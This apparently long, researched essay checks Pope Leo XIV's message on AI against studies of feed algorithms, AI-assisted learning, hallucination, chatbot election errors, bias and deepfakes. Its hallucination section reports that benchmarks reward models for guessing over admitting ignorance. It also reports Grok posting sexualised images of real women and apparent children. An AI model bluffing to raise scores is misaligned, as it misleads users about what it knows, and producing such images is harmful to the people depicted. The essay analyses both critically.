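In the largest early experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, showed others fewer reshared posts, and showed others less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes altered political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the last of these results. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and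 untrustworthy content on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a George Washington University institute. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both platforms.

Switching off a feed algorithm may be a poor way to measure its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Those who switched the other way hardly changed their views. The algorithm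 had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

This could explain why the Meta experiments found so little, but it doesn't support Leo's claim about polarisation. X's algorithm moved opinions in one direction without driving the two sides further apart, and neither switch measurably affected how people felt about the two parties.

Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings by targeting hostile posts directly. During the 2024 election campaign, their browser extension moved these posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People who saw fewer of them ended about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. Participants' anger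 and sadness also changed while they scrolled, but not measurably in the survey afterwards. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The broadest field experiment so far is Stray, Baker and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets with varied politics. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no measurable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

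Leo remarks that engagement is profitable. Stray and colleagues found that people with the alternative rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a platform can make its feed calmer without losing much of its users' time. However, these people reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

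These two experiments show that platforms could reduce hostility a little, but not how much of it the platforms caused. A defender of Leo could answer that experiments on individual users miss the largest effect. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrily because anger spreads, everyone reads the angrier posts, including people with chronological feeds, so comparing the groups cannot detect the change. Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation. Leo may therefore be right about polarisation, but it would be an exaggeration to say there is "abundant evidence" for that claim.

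### Practising with an AI that gives the answers

Leo warns against "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an omniscient "friend" and an "oracle" of all advice. He expects such reliance to weaken people's cognitive, emotional and communication skills. He also grants that AI can help people with their tasks, so his objection is to using it uncritically.

Researchers have tested the cognitive part by letting people work with AI and then taking it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved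 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the later test. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than those who had practised without AI.

The students could easily have taken their success in practice for progress. Bastani and colleagues think they used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

Adults show a similar pattern after a quarter of an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of the participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared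 with 11% for the other group.

That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The results depended on how people had used the AI:

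| Use of the AI during practice | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all, though it was available (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (comparison group) | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the results do not show that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the AI did better than the comparison group, which also worked without its help. They were probably more determined or more skilled to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the short pretest did not clearly differ. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, and people may try harder at work or in an exam.

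GPT-5 had the correct solutions in these experiments, so the harm did not come from bad answers. Chatbots do make factual errors, but even an assistant that knew everything would leave people without practice. This is the strongest point in Leo's favour. Liu and colleagues contrast such an assistant with a good mentor, who sometimes refuses to help because the student needs to learn.

### Learning a skill and losing one

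Professionals can also finish a task without learning from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz afterwards. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and fixed them themselves.

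Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and published its own summary of the unwelcome result. The study is small, but bias in the company's favour can't explain that result.

It can be hard to do without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants used AI when they were supposed to work without it. About a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings.

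The experiments described so far mostly show that people fail to learn, or miss a chance to practise. Leo goes further and claims that AI will "diminish" skills people already have. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for years, ideally with a comparison group that had agreed to use less AI. A review in *PAUSE* (2026) describes the closest evidence, an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. This is also mainly evidence about learning, but it comes from ordinary study and covers a much longer period than the experiments.

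*PAUSE* also reports a study of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially the young. The study cannot show whether AI weakened their thinking or whether people who already disliked thinking hard used AI more.

### The MIT essay experiment

The best-known study in this debate is one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, some of them wrote without help and still showed signs of lower engagement. The researchers called the long-term harm "cognitive debt".

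Only 18 people took part in that fourth session, the one relevant to Leo's claim about lasting harm. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They add that weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a different strategy, and that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tools. Delegating some of the work therefore did not by itself damage memory. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from scientists against reading too much into the experiment.

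The result about quoting does not show that people's brains have deteriorated. People remember sentences they have composed better than sentences they have pasted, and this would be true even if a friend had written the essay.

### When AI helps people learn

Leo cannot assume that everyone who turns to AI for help will learn less. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people that compared mathematics help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors and no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and about 2% with no help, and there was no statistically clear difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors'.

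When learners use AI, it matters most whether they still do the part of the work that the exercise is meant to teach. A pupil who is learning to write an argument can let AI check the spelling without losing much. If the AI chooses the argument, the pupil may hand in a better essay but learn nothing about arguing. A pupil who is learning to spell would lose more from the spelling check than from letting AI choose the argument.

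Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how the programmers worked. Four people who let the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who also let it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their mistakes scored lowest, averaging 24%. They asked many questions, but about how to get the code to work rather than why it had failed.

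These groups are very small, and curious people may both ask better questions and learn more. Bastani and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they randomly assigned students to the two chatbots. Replacing answers with hints largely removed the harm but did not improve test results. Teachers and designers can therefore do part of what Leo asks people to do through willpower, for instance by having the software wait until a student has tried a problem before it helps.

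A sceptic could still ask why anyone should keep a skill that a machine performs better. Few people regret giving up long division for calculators. Shen and Tamkin answer that people need to understand code in order to supervise the AI that writes it. This is a good reason for programmers, but it weakens wherever AI can also check the work reliably. Leo thinks instead that people received their talents in order to grow in relation to God and others, so they would lose something by giving up a skill even if the machine's work were perfect. Test scores cannot confirm or refute that, and a reader who rejects the theology may still agree that some abilities, such as forming one's own opinion, are worth having for their own sake.

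Leo's claims about emotional and communication skills go beyond these experiments, which cover mathematics, reading, programming and essays.

### "Unthought thoughts" and creative work

Leo then turns to artists and their audiences. He fears that AI will turn people into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts". In the official English version, such products are "without ownership or love". Catholic News Service's version is "without authorship, without love", which makes better sense because a company can own a song that no person wrote.

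"Unthought" is a fair description of a birthday poem that someone orders from a chatbot and sends without reading, but not of a novel whose writer gives a chatbot the plot, rejects nine drafts and rewrites the tenth. Participants in Kosmyna and colleagues' study seem to have recognized this difference, since those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays. Stanković and colleagues suggest that this feeling may have been accurate, because the ChatGPT users had written less of the text themselves.

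People do not always realise that AI produced what they are reading or hearing. Most people who debated GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' experiment recognised it as an AI, but none of the Reddit users in the secret Zurich experiment reported any suspicion. The debaters were asked whether their opponent was a human or an AI, while the Reddit users, like most readers and listeners, had no particular reason to wonder. Both experiments concerned arguments, however, and people may notice different things in a song or a novel.

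AI can affect how people receive human writing even when they don't mistake it for AI writing. *PAUSE* observes that once any message could plausibly come from AI, personal writing becomes a weaker sign of sincerity for everyone. A widow may wonder whether a man wrote his letter of condolence himself, even if he spent an evening on it. Leo does not make this point about art. It follows from his view that communication is a relationship between people, but a listener who only wants a pleasant tune loses nothing.

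Leo is right that developers use literature to train AI, but training does not change a novel, and people can still read it for their own reasons. Living artists have more to lose, because their work may help train a system that competes with them for commissions. Leo's prediction that much of the creative industry could disappear depends on whether enough people will keep paying for human work. That is a separate question from artists' legal rights, and experiments on individual users cannot settle it.

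Some evidence from everyday writing supports Leo's concern about people who give up creating. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails. The improvement did not carry over when the same people later wrote without AI.

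## Statistical probability presented as knowledge

Leo XIV's complaint about inaccurate AI is sharper in Italian than in English. In the Vatican's original text, he writes that AI systems "spacciano" statistical probability for knowledge. The verb means to pass something off, and Italians also use it for dealing drugs or spending forged money. The official English translation uses "present", which carries no accusation. Leo adds that these systems offer at most approximations to the truth, some of which are real "allucinazioni". Hallucination is the usual technical term for a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the French translation keeps it. The English has "outright delusions", which also implies that software holds beliefs, something Leo probably did not mean to suggest. English readers may therefore not notice that he is referring to a well-known fault of LLMs.

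His complaint accurately describes how LLMs work, but his judgement about what their answers are worth does not follow from that description.

### From probabilities to sentences

An LLM gets the probabilities of the possible next pieces of text, or tokens, by scoring each one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

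Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next. If "Canberra" scores 5, "Sydney" 3 and "a" 2, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Software that always took the most likely token would write "Canberra". Many chatbots choose partly at random, which makes their writing more varied but means they would sometimes write "Sydney".

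The percentages estimate how likely each word is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. "Sydney" might get its 11% because many people mistake it for the capital. The word "a" lowers the probability of "Canberra" even though "a" could also begin a true statement, such as that the capital is a planned city. But when thousands of texts mention a fact, the most likely continuation is usually correct.

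### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model will make errors whenever it has to imitate text that contains too little information about some facts, even if everything in that text is true. The paper rejects the common explanation that LLMs hallucinate because they produce text one token at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

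"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model without enough evidence of the date has to guess. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The correct date is in autumn.

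The mathematical argument treats the model as a judge of other people's statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and rejects it otherwise. Leaving out some small corrections, Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

A model that can tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones no better than a coin toss misjudges half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates the error rate for such facts from how often each one appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom be wrong about Einstein's, which appears many times.

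These results apply to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinations altogether by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others, although an earlier paper was titled *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Chatbots could be trained to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage developers from doing so.

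### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions on a 100-question test without guessing, and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on all 40, and the other answers "I don't know".

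| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty for falsehoods, the model that produced 28 of them ranks above the one that produced none, so a developer who wants a high ranking will prefer the first model.

A tester can set the penalty to discourage guesses below any chosen level of confidence, t. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × penalty. With a penalty of t / (1 − t), that score is above zero only when p is greater than t. A tester who wants answers only from models that are more than 75% sure should take off 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points for each error. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 30% confidence, a guess has an expected score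 of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model scores better by admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want testers to state in the instructions of these tests how confident a model should be before answering, because adding a few tests for hallucination would hardly affect the rankings. This would probably help, though developers share the responsibility, since they decide how much to care about rankings. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

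This argument supports Leo's Italian verb better than his reference to probability. A student who bluffs in an exam passes off a guess as knowledge, and is dishonest in hiding the uncertainty. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain also works with probabilities but deceives nobody. LLMs often have usable probabilities to report. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards.

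### Errors about news and voting

Leo is most concerned about public information, where chatbots still make many mistakes. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

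News reports usually lead with the 45%, but the 20% is closer to what Leo means by inaccuracy. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because the assistants compete with them for audiences. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) hoped to repeat the study regularly. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although companies had replaced many of the models by then.

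Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on newer tests of seven chatbots and AI search tools, which concerned the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer about a third of the time, Copilot about a quarter and ChatGPT about a tenth. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

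Error rates depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions, including those about candidates. But in a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that many of the wrong or biased answers in that study sounded confident, which made them more misleading.

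### Proofs and calculations

The same kind of software can be extremely reliable on other tasks. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, followed the next day. OpenAI published both, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026). Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how plausible the steps look. People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

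Lean checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. The theorem is no less certain even if the model generated every line by probability and discarded a thousand failed attempts.

Models can also be reliable without such a checker. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49. Graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

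These were well-defined problems, and a model capable of the physics can work out the answer from the question. A chatbot can't work out a county's voter registration deadline that way. It has to find the current rule, and an old page with last year's date may look just as reliable. Success in physics therefore doesn't show how well the same model will answer a voter's question.

### Whether a probable answer can be knowledge

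Leo infers that because an LLM's answer comes from statistical probability, it is "at best" an approximation of the truth. The proof in Lean is a counterexample, and so is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", which is true regardless of how it was produced. A wrong birthday isn't an approximation of the truth in the way that a rounded value of pi is.

It is a mistake to judge how well an answer is supported only by how it was produced. Mathematicians find proofs through hunches and trial and error, and nobody trusts the results less for it, because others can check them. A reporter who hears about a fire from an unreliable neighbour and then goes to see it knows there is a fire, even though the tip alone made it only probable.

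Leo's sentence is easier to defend if it is about readers who check nothing and have only the chatbot's record to rely on. If a chatbot has answered 49 out of 50 similar questions correctly, readers have good reason to believe its next answer, and many philosophers would accept that people can gain knowledge from a source that reliable. Getting about six out of seven right is not good enough for a voting deadline, especially when the wrong answers sound as certain as the right ones. On this reading, Leo's warning applies to unchecked answers on subjects where chatbots often fail. Those subjects include much of the news, but not everything an AI system produces.

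### Syntax, semantics and the Chinese room

Earlier in the message, Leo XIV fears that relying on AI will erode people's ability to "distinguish between syntax and semantics". Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what they mean. Leo does not explain why the distinction matters for AI, but philosophers will recognise it from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

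Searle imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes back others. Chinese readers take these for excellent answers, but Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer, which also handles symbols by their form, cannot understand anything just by running a program.

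The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. His critics think this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a second process in his head might understand Chinese without his being aware of it.

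Other philosophers would give the program cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "hamburger" had some connection with hamburgers. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols. Others respond by imagining a program that copies the activity of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this would reproduce the pattern of activity but not the brain's power to cause understanding. Critics ask what that power is, and how we know that other people have it, if not from their behaviour. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

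Leo's argument does not depend on hallucinations, because it is about understanding rather than accuracy. The answers that come out of Searle's room are perfect, and if Searle is right, a machine could understand nothing and still never make a mistake. People, meanwhile, make mistakes all the time in languages they understand. So neither hallucinations nor correct answers prove whether an LLM understands.

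Leo's own sentence is about what happens to people, and the distinction is useful here. A grammatical, well-organised paragraph used to suggest that its writer had at least studied the subject. Chatbots write such paragraphs whether or not the content is right, so readers who judge a claim by its fluency are relying on form when they need to check meaning and evidence.

### Bias in what models answer

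Leo writes that AI models take on the worldview of the people who build them, that they reproduce prejudices from their data, and that the data represent some social groups inadequately. Bias is hard to measure when researchers must first decide what a neutral answer would be. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose writer is one of Forum AI's experts, reports that the experts found a clear partisan lean in some answers, but people of different politics could disagree about which answers those were.

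Innovating for the Public Good asked chatbots the same four questions in English and Spanish about election races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

A Spanish-speaking citizen therefore gets less help exercising the same right to vote, which fits Leo's concern about existing inequalities. The comparison doesn't show why. The models may have learned from too little Spanish text, the safeguards may be stricter in Spanish, or the states may publish too few Spanish pages for a chatbot to find. Only the first would be a fault in the training data, and the comparison doesn't test for stereotypes or developers' worldview. A refusal may also do less harm than a wrong date, if the voter then asks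 someone else.

### Unchecked sources and fewer reporters

Leo thinks that unverified sources, together with the crisis in field reporting, can feed disinformation. For the *Washington Post* investigation *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots made for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Many of the errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, and those sites also seemed to contain AI-made text. In such cases, a chatbot repeats another program's mistake, which no person has checked.

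Chatbots also depend on reporters. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, local and regional news made up 17% of all citations and national news 10.8%. The local news share rose to 31% for questions based on political attacks on candidates. If a local paper closes, a chatbot has to answer such questions from whatever is left, which may be a partisan site or an AI-made page.

Chatbots may in turn make it harder for newspapers to survive. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Publishers earn little from readers who never visit their sites. Barbara Massing, the head of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, warns in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that missing attribution also threatens fact-checked journalism. This fear is reasonable, but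 local papers were losing advertising and staff long before chatbots, and the data on clicks and citations don't show how many reporting jobs have been lost because of AI.

More reporting would not fully solve the problem either. British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on those claims, and several models repeated misinformation both times.

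The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found overall trust in news at 37%, its lowest since 2015. That fits Leo's fear of mistrust, but only 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, so chatbot answers can't directly explain much of the decline. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in most individual news brands held up in the same survey. People seem to have lost more confidence in the news they come across than in the outlets they know.

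## Copied faces and voices

Leo XIV writes that AI can deceive people by "usurping our faces and voices". A fake video of Leo himself appeared on YouTube nine days after his election.

### How software learns a face or a voice

Early deepfake software usually needed hundreds of pictures or hours of speech from the person being copied. Newer systems need much less because they have already been trained on many other people. A voice model trained on thousands of speakers has learned how voices differ in pitch, rhythm and accent, and how each kind of voice pronounces a sentence. It only needs a new recording to identify what is particular to that speaker. The software converts the recording into a list of numbers, roughly a position on a map of possible voices, and can then read any text aloud in that voice. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, even used a commercial program to blend pairs of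 public figures' voices in chosen proportions.

Developers often train image generators by adding random noise to pictures and having a model learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description or a photograph. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes an older method that trains two networks against each other. One produces faces and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so the first network's faces become steadily harder to distinguish from real ones.

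A deepfake video can combine real footage with a cloned voice and a redrawn mouth. Public figures are easy targets because there is so much material to copy, but a few holiday clips may now be enough to fake anyone else.

### Whether people can tell

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether they were hearing one person or two. Tang and Groh did the same with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures.

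| Pair of recordings | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh emphasise that listeners took the clone for a different person in 41% of responses, but listeners also took two real recordings of one speaker for different people 31% of the time. The clone was therefore only ten percentage points less convincing than the speaker's own voice. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. A fraudster can also blame a cold or a bad line for any difference.

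Judging whether a single voice is real is harder still. Another 300 people in Barrington and colleagues' study recognised clones as AI 61% of the time and real voices as real 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%. Knowing the speaker does not necessarily help. The same paper cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor identified a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases.

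The worst result comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people heard 16 imitation scam calls and judged only 37.5% correctly. With so few listeners and clips, the study does not show that people generally do worse than chance, and the AI voices were stock ones rather than copies of anyone. The listeners said they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the human and AI scripts. Most listeners also mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI.

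People can do worse than guessing at spotting fake faces. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues used ChatGPT to make pictures of people who do not exist and matched them to real photographs. Their 110 participants recognised only about 20% of the synthetic faces, mostly because they tended to answer "real photo". The researchers had adjusted the blur and colour of the synthetic pictures to match the real ones, which someone making a fake could also do. They then made pictures of celebrities, and people could not tell those from photographs either.

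Some findings are less bleak. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people judged real faces to be real more often than they did synthetic ones. But those who were good at spotting fake faces were not reliably good at spotting fake voices, so there may be no general talent for detection that an employer or a bank could look for. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that training people to listen for particular cues modestly improves detection. Leo's statement that reality and fiction are becoming hard to distinguish is therefore well supported, at least for people relying only on their eyes and ears.

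### Fraud and bullying

The message mentions "digital fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes" together, although the evidence on how common they are differs. The FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. The count includes AI-written messages as well as copied voices and faces, but only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and reported it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, who appeared to be his colleagues, were deepfakes.

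Copying a voice can cost very little. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording was paid $150 and used a service that costs as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million.

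UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The figure is an estimate from surveys, in which some children will have kept quiet and others may not know such a picture exists. A classmate can make a deepfake from an ordinary school photograph, so the bullying Leo mentions and the sexual abuse are often the same act.

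### The Grok images

The largest case was under way when the message appeared. From late December 2025, users of X replied to photographs of women, and some of children, by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

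X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, and critics accused it of selling the abuse. In mid-January it said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another on 26 January, two days after Leo published his message. He does not mention Grok, and the timing was a coincidence, since he had chosen his theme by September.

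Hardly anyone who saw these pictures in the replies was deceived, because the request usually appeared just above the picture. The clear marking Leo demands would therefore not have helped the women, but his objection to using people's likenesses without consent does apply to them.

### Fakes of Leo XIV

One of the first fake videos of Leo to spread widely lasted 36 minutes and showed him praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* (2025) traced the footage to Leo's speech of 12 May 2025 to the reporters who had covered his election. In that speech he had asked for responsibility in the use of AI. Someone had replaced the sound, probably with a cloned voice. An attentive viewer could have noticed signs such as background music, a blurred mouth and two pronunciations of Traoré's name. According to Catholic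 News Service's *Vatican warns about fake pope quotes, videos* (2025), the accent was not Leo's. The video still got at least a million views before YouTube closed the account.

Vatican News published a warning on 21 May and advised people to check quotations on the Vatican's website, but the fakes continued. In June, pictures of Leo falling down a flight of stairs led an acquaintance to ask if he was all right. Catholic News Agency's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) quotes Leo as saying the pictures were "so good that they thought it was me". By September the Vatican had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube, and was receiving dozens of reports from the public every day. It admitted it could not refute every fake. Most of the videos had only a few hundred views, but one about the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk had 445,000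 within a week.

The fakes have continued since the message. In February, The Catholic Herald (2026) described YouTube videos apparently aimed at elderly Catholics. In October Leo had a lung operation, and the real news from the Vatican made the false news more believable. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen*, found that pictures of him collapsing were AI-made, although the operation and a cancer diagnosis were real. Other pictures seemed to show him in his hospital room, and Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale e quelle foto generate* (2026) pointed out that they gave the impression that someone had violated his privacy.

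Some fakes rely on the reputation of news organisations rather than the pope's face or voice. In the autumn a Russian campaign circulated three videos made to look like reports by Agence France-Presse and *Corriere della Sera*, according to IDMO's *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026). One was about a supposed attack by Muslim pupils on the pope's motorcade in France. The other two attributed invented statements to his secretary.

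Leo has also refused to authorise a copy of himself. In an interview on 30 July 2025, he said that someone had asked to create an artificial pope that would give website visitors a personal audience and answer their questions. "I'm not going to authorize that," he replied, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025). Visitors would presumably have known that it was software, but it would still have given answers that Leo had never considered, in his voice and apparently with his approval. A Catholic who asked it about a divorce or a dying parent might well have acted on the reply.

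### Labels, watermarks and signed records

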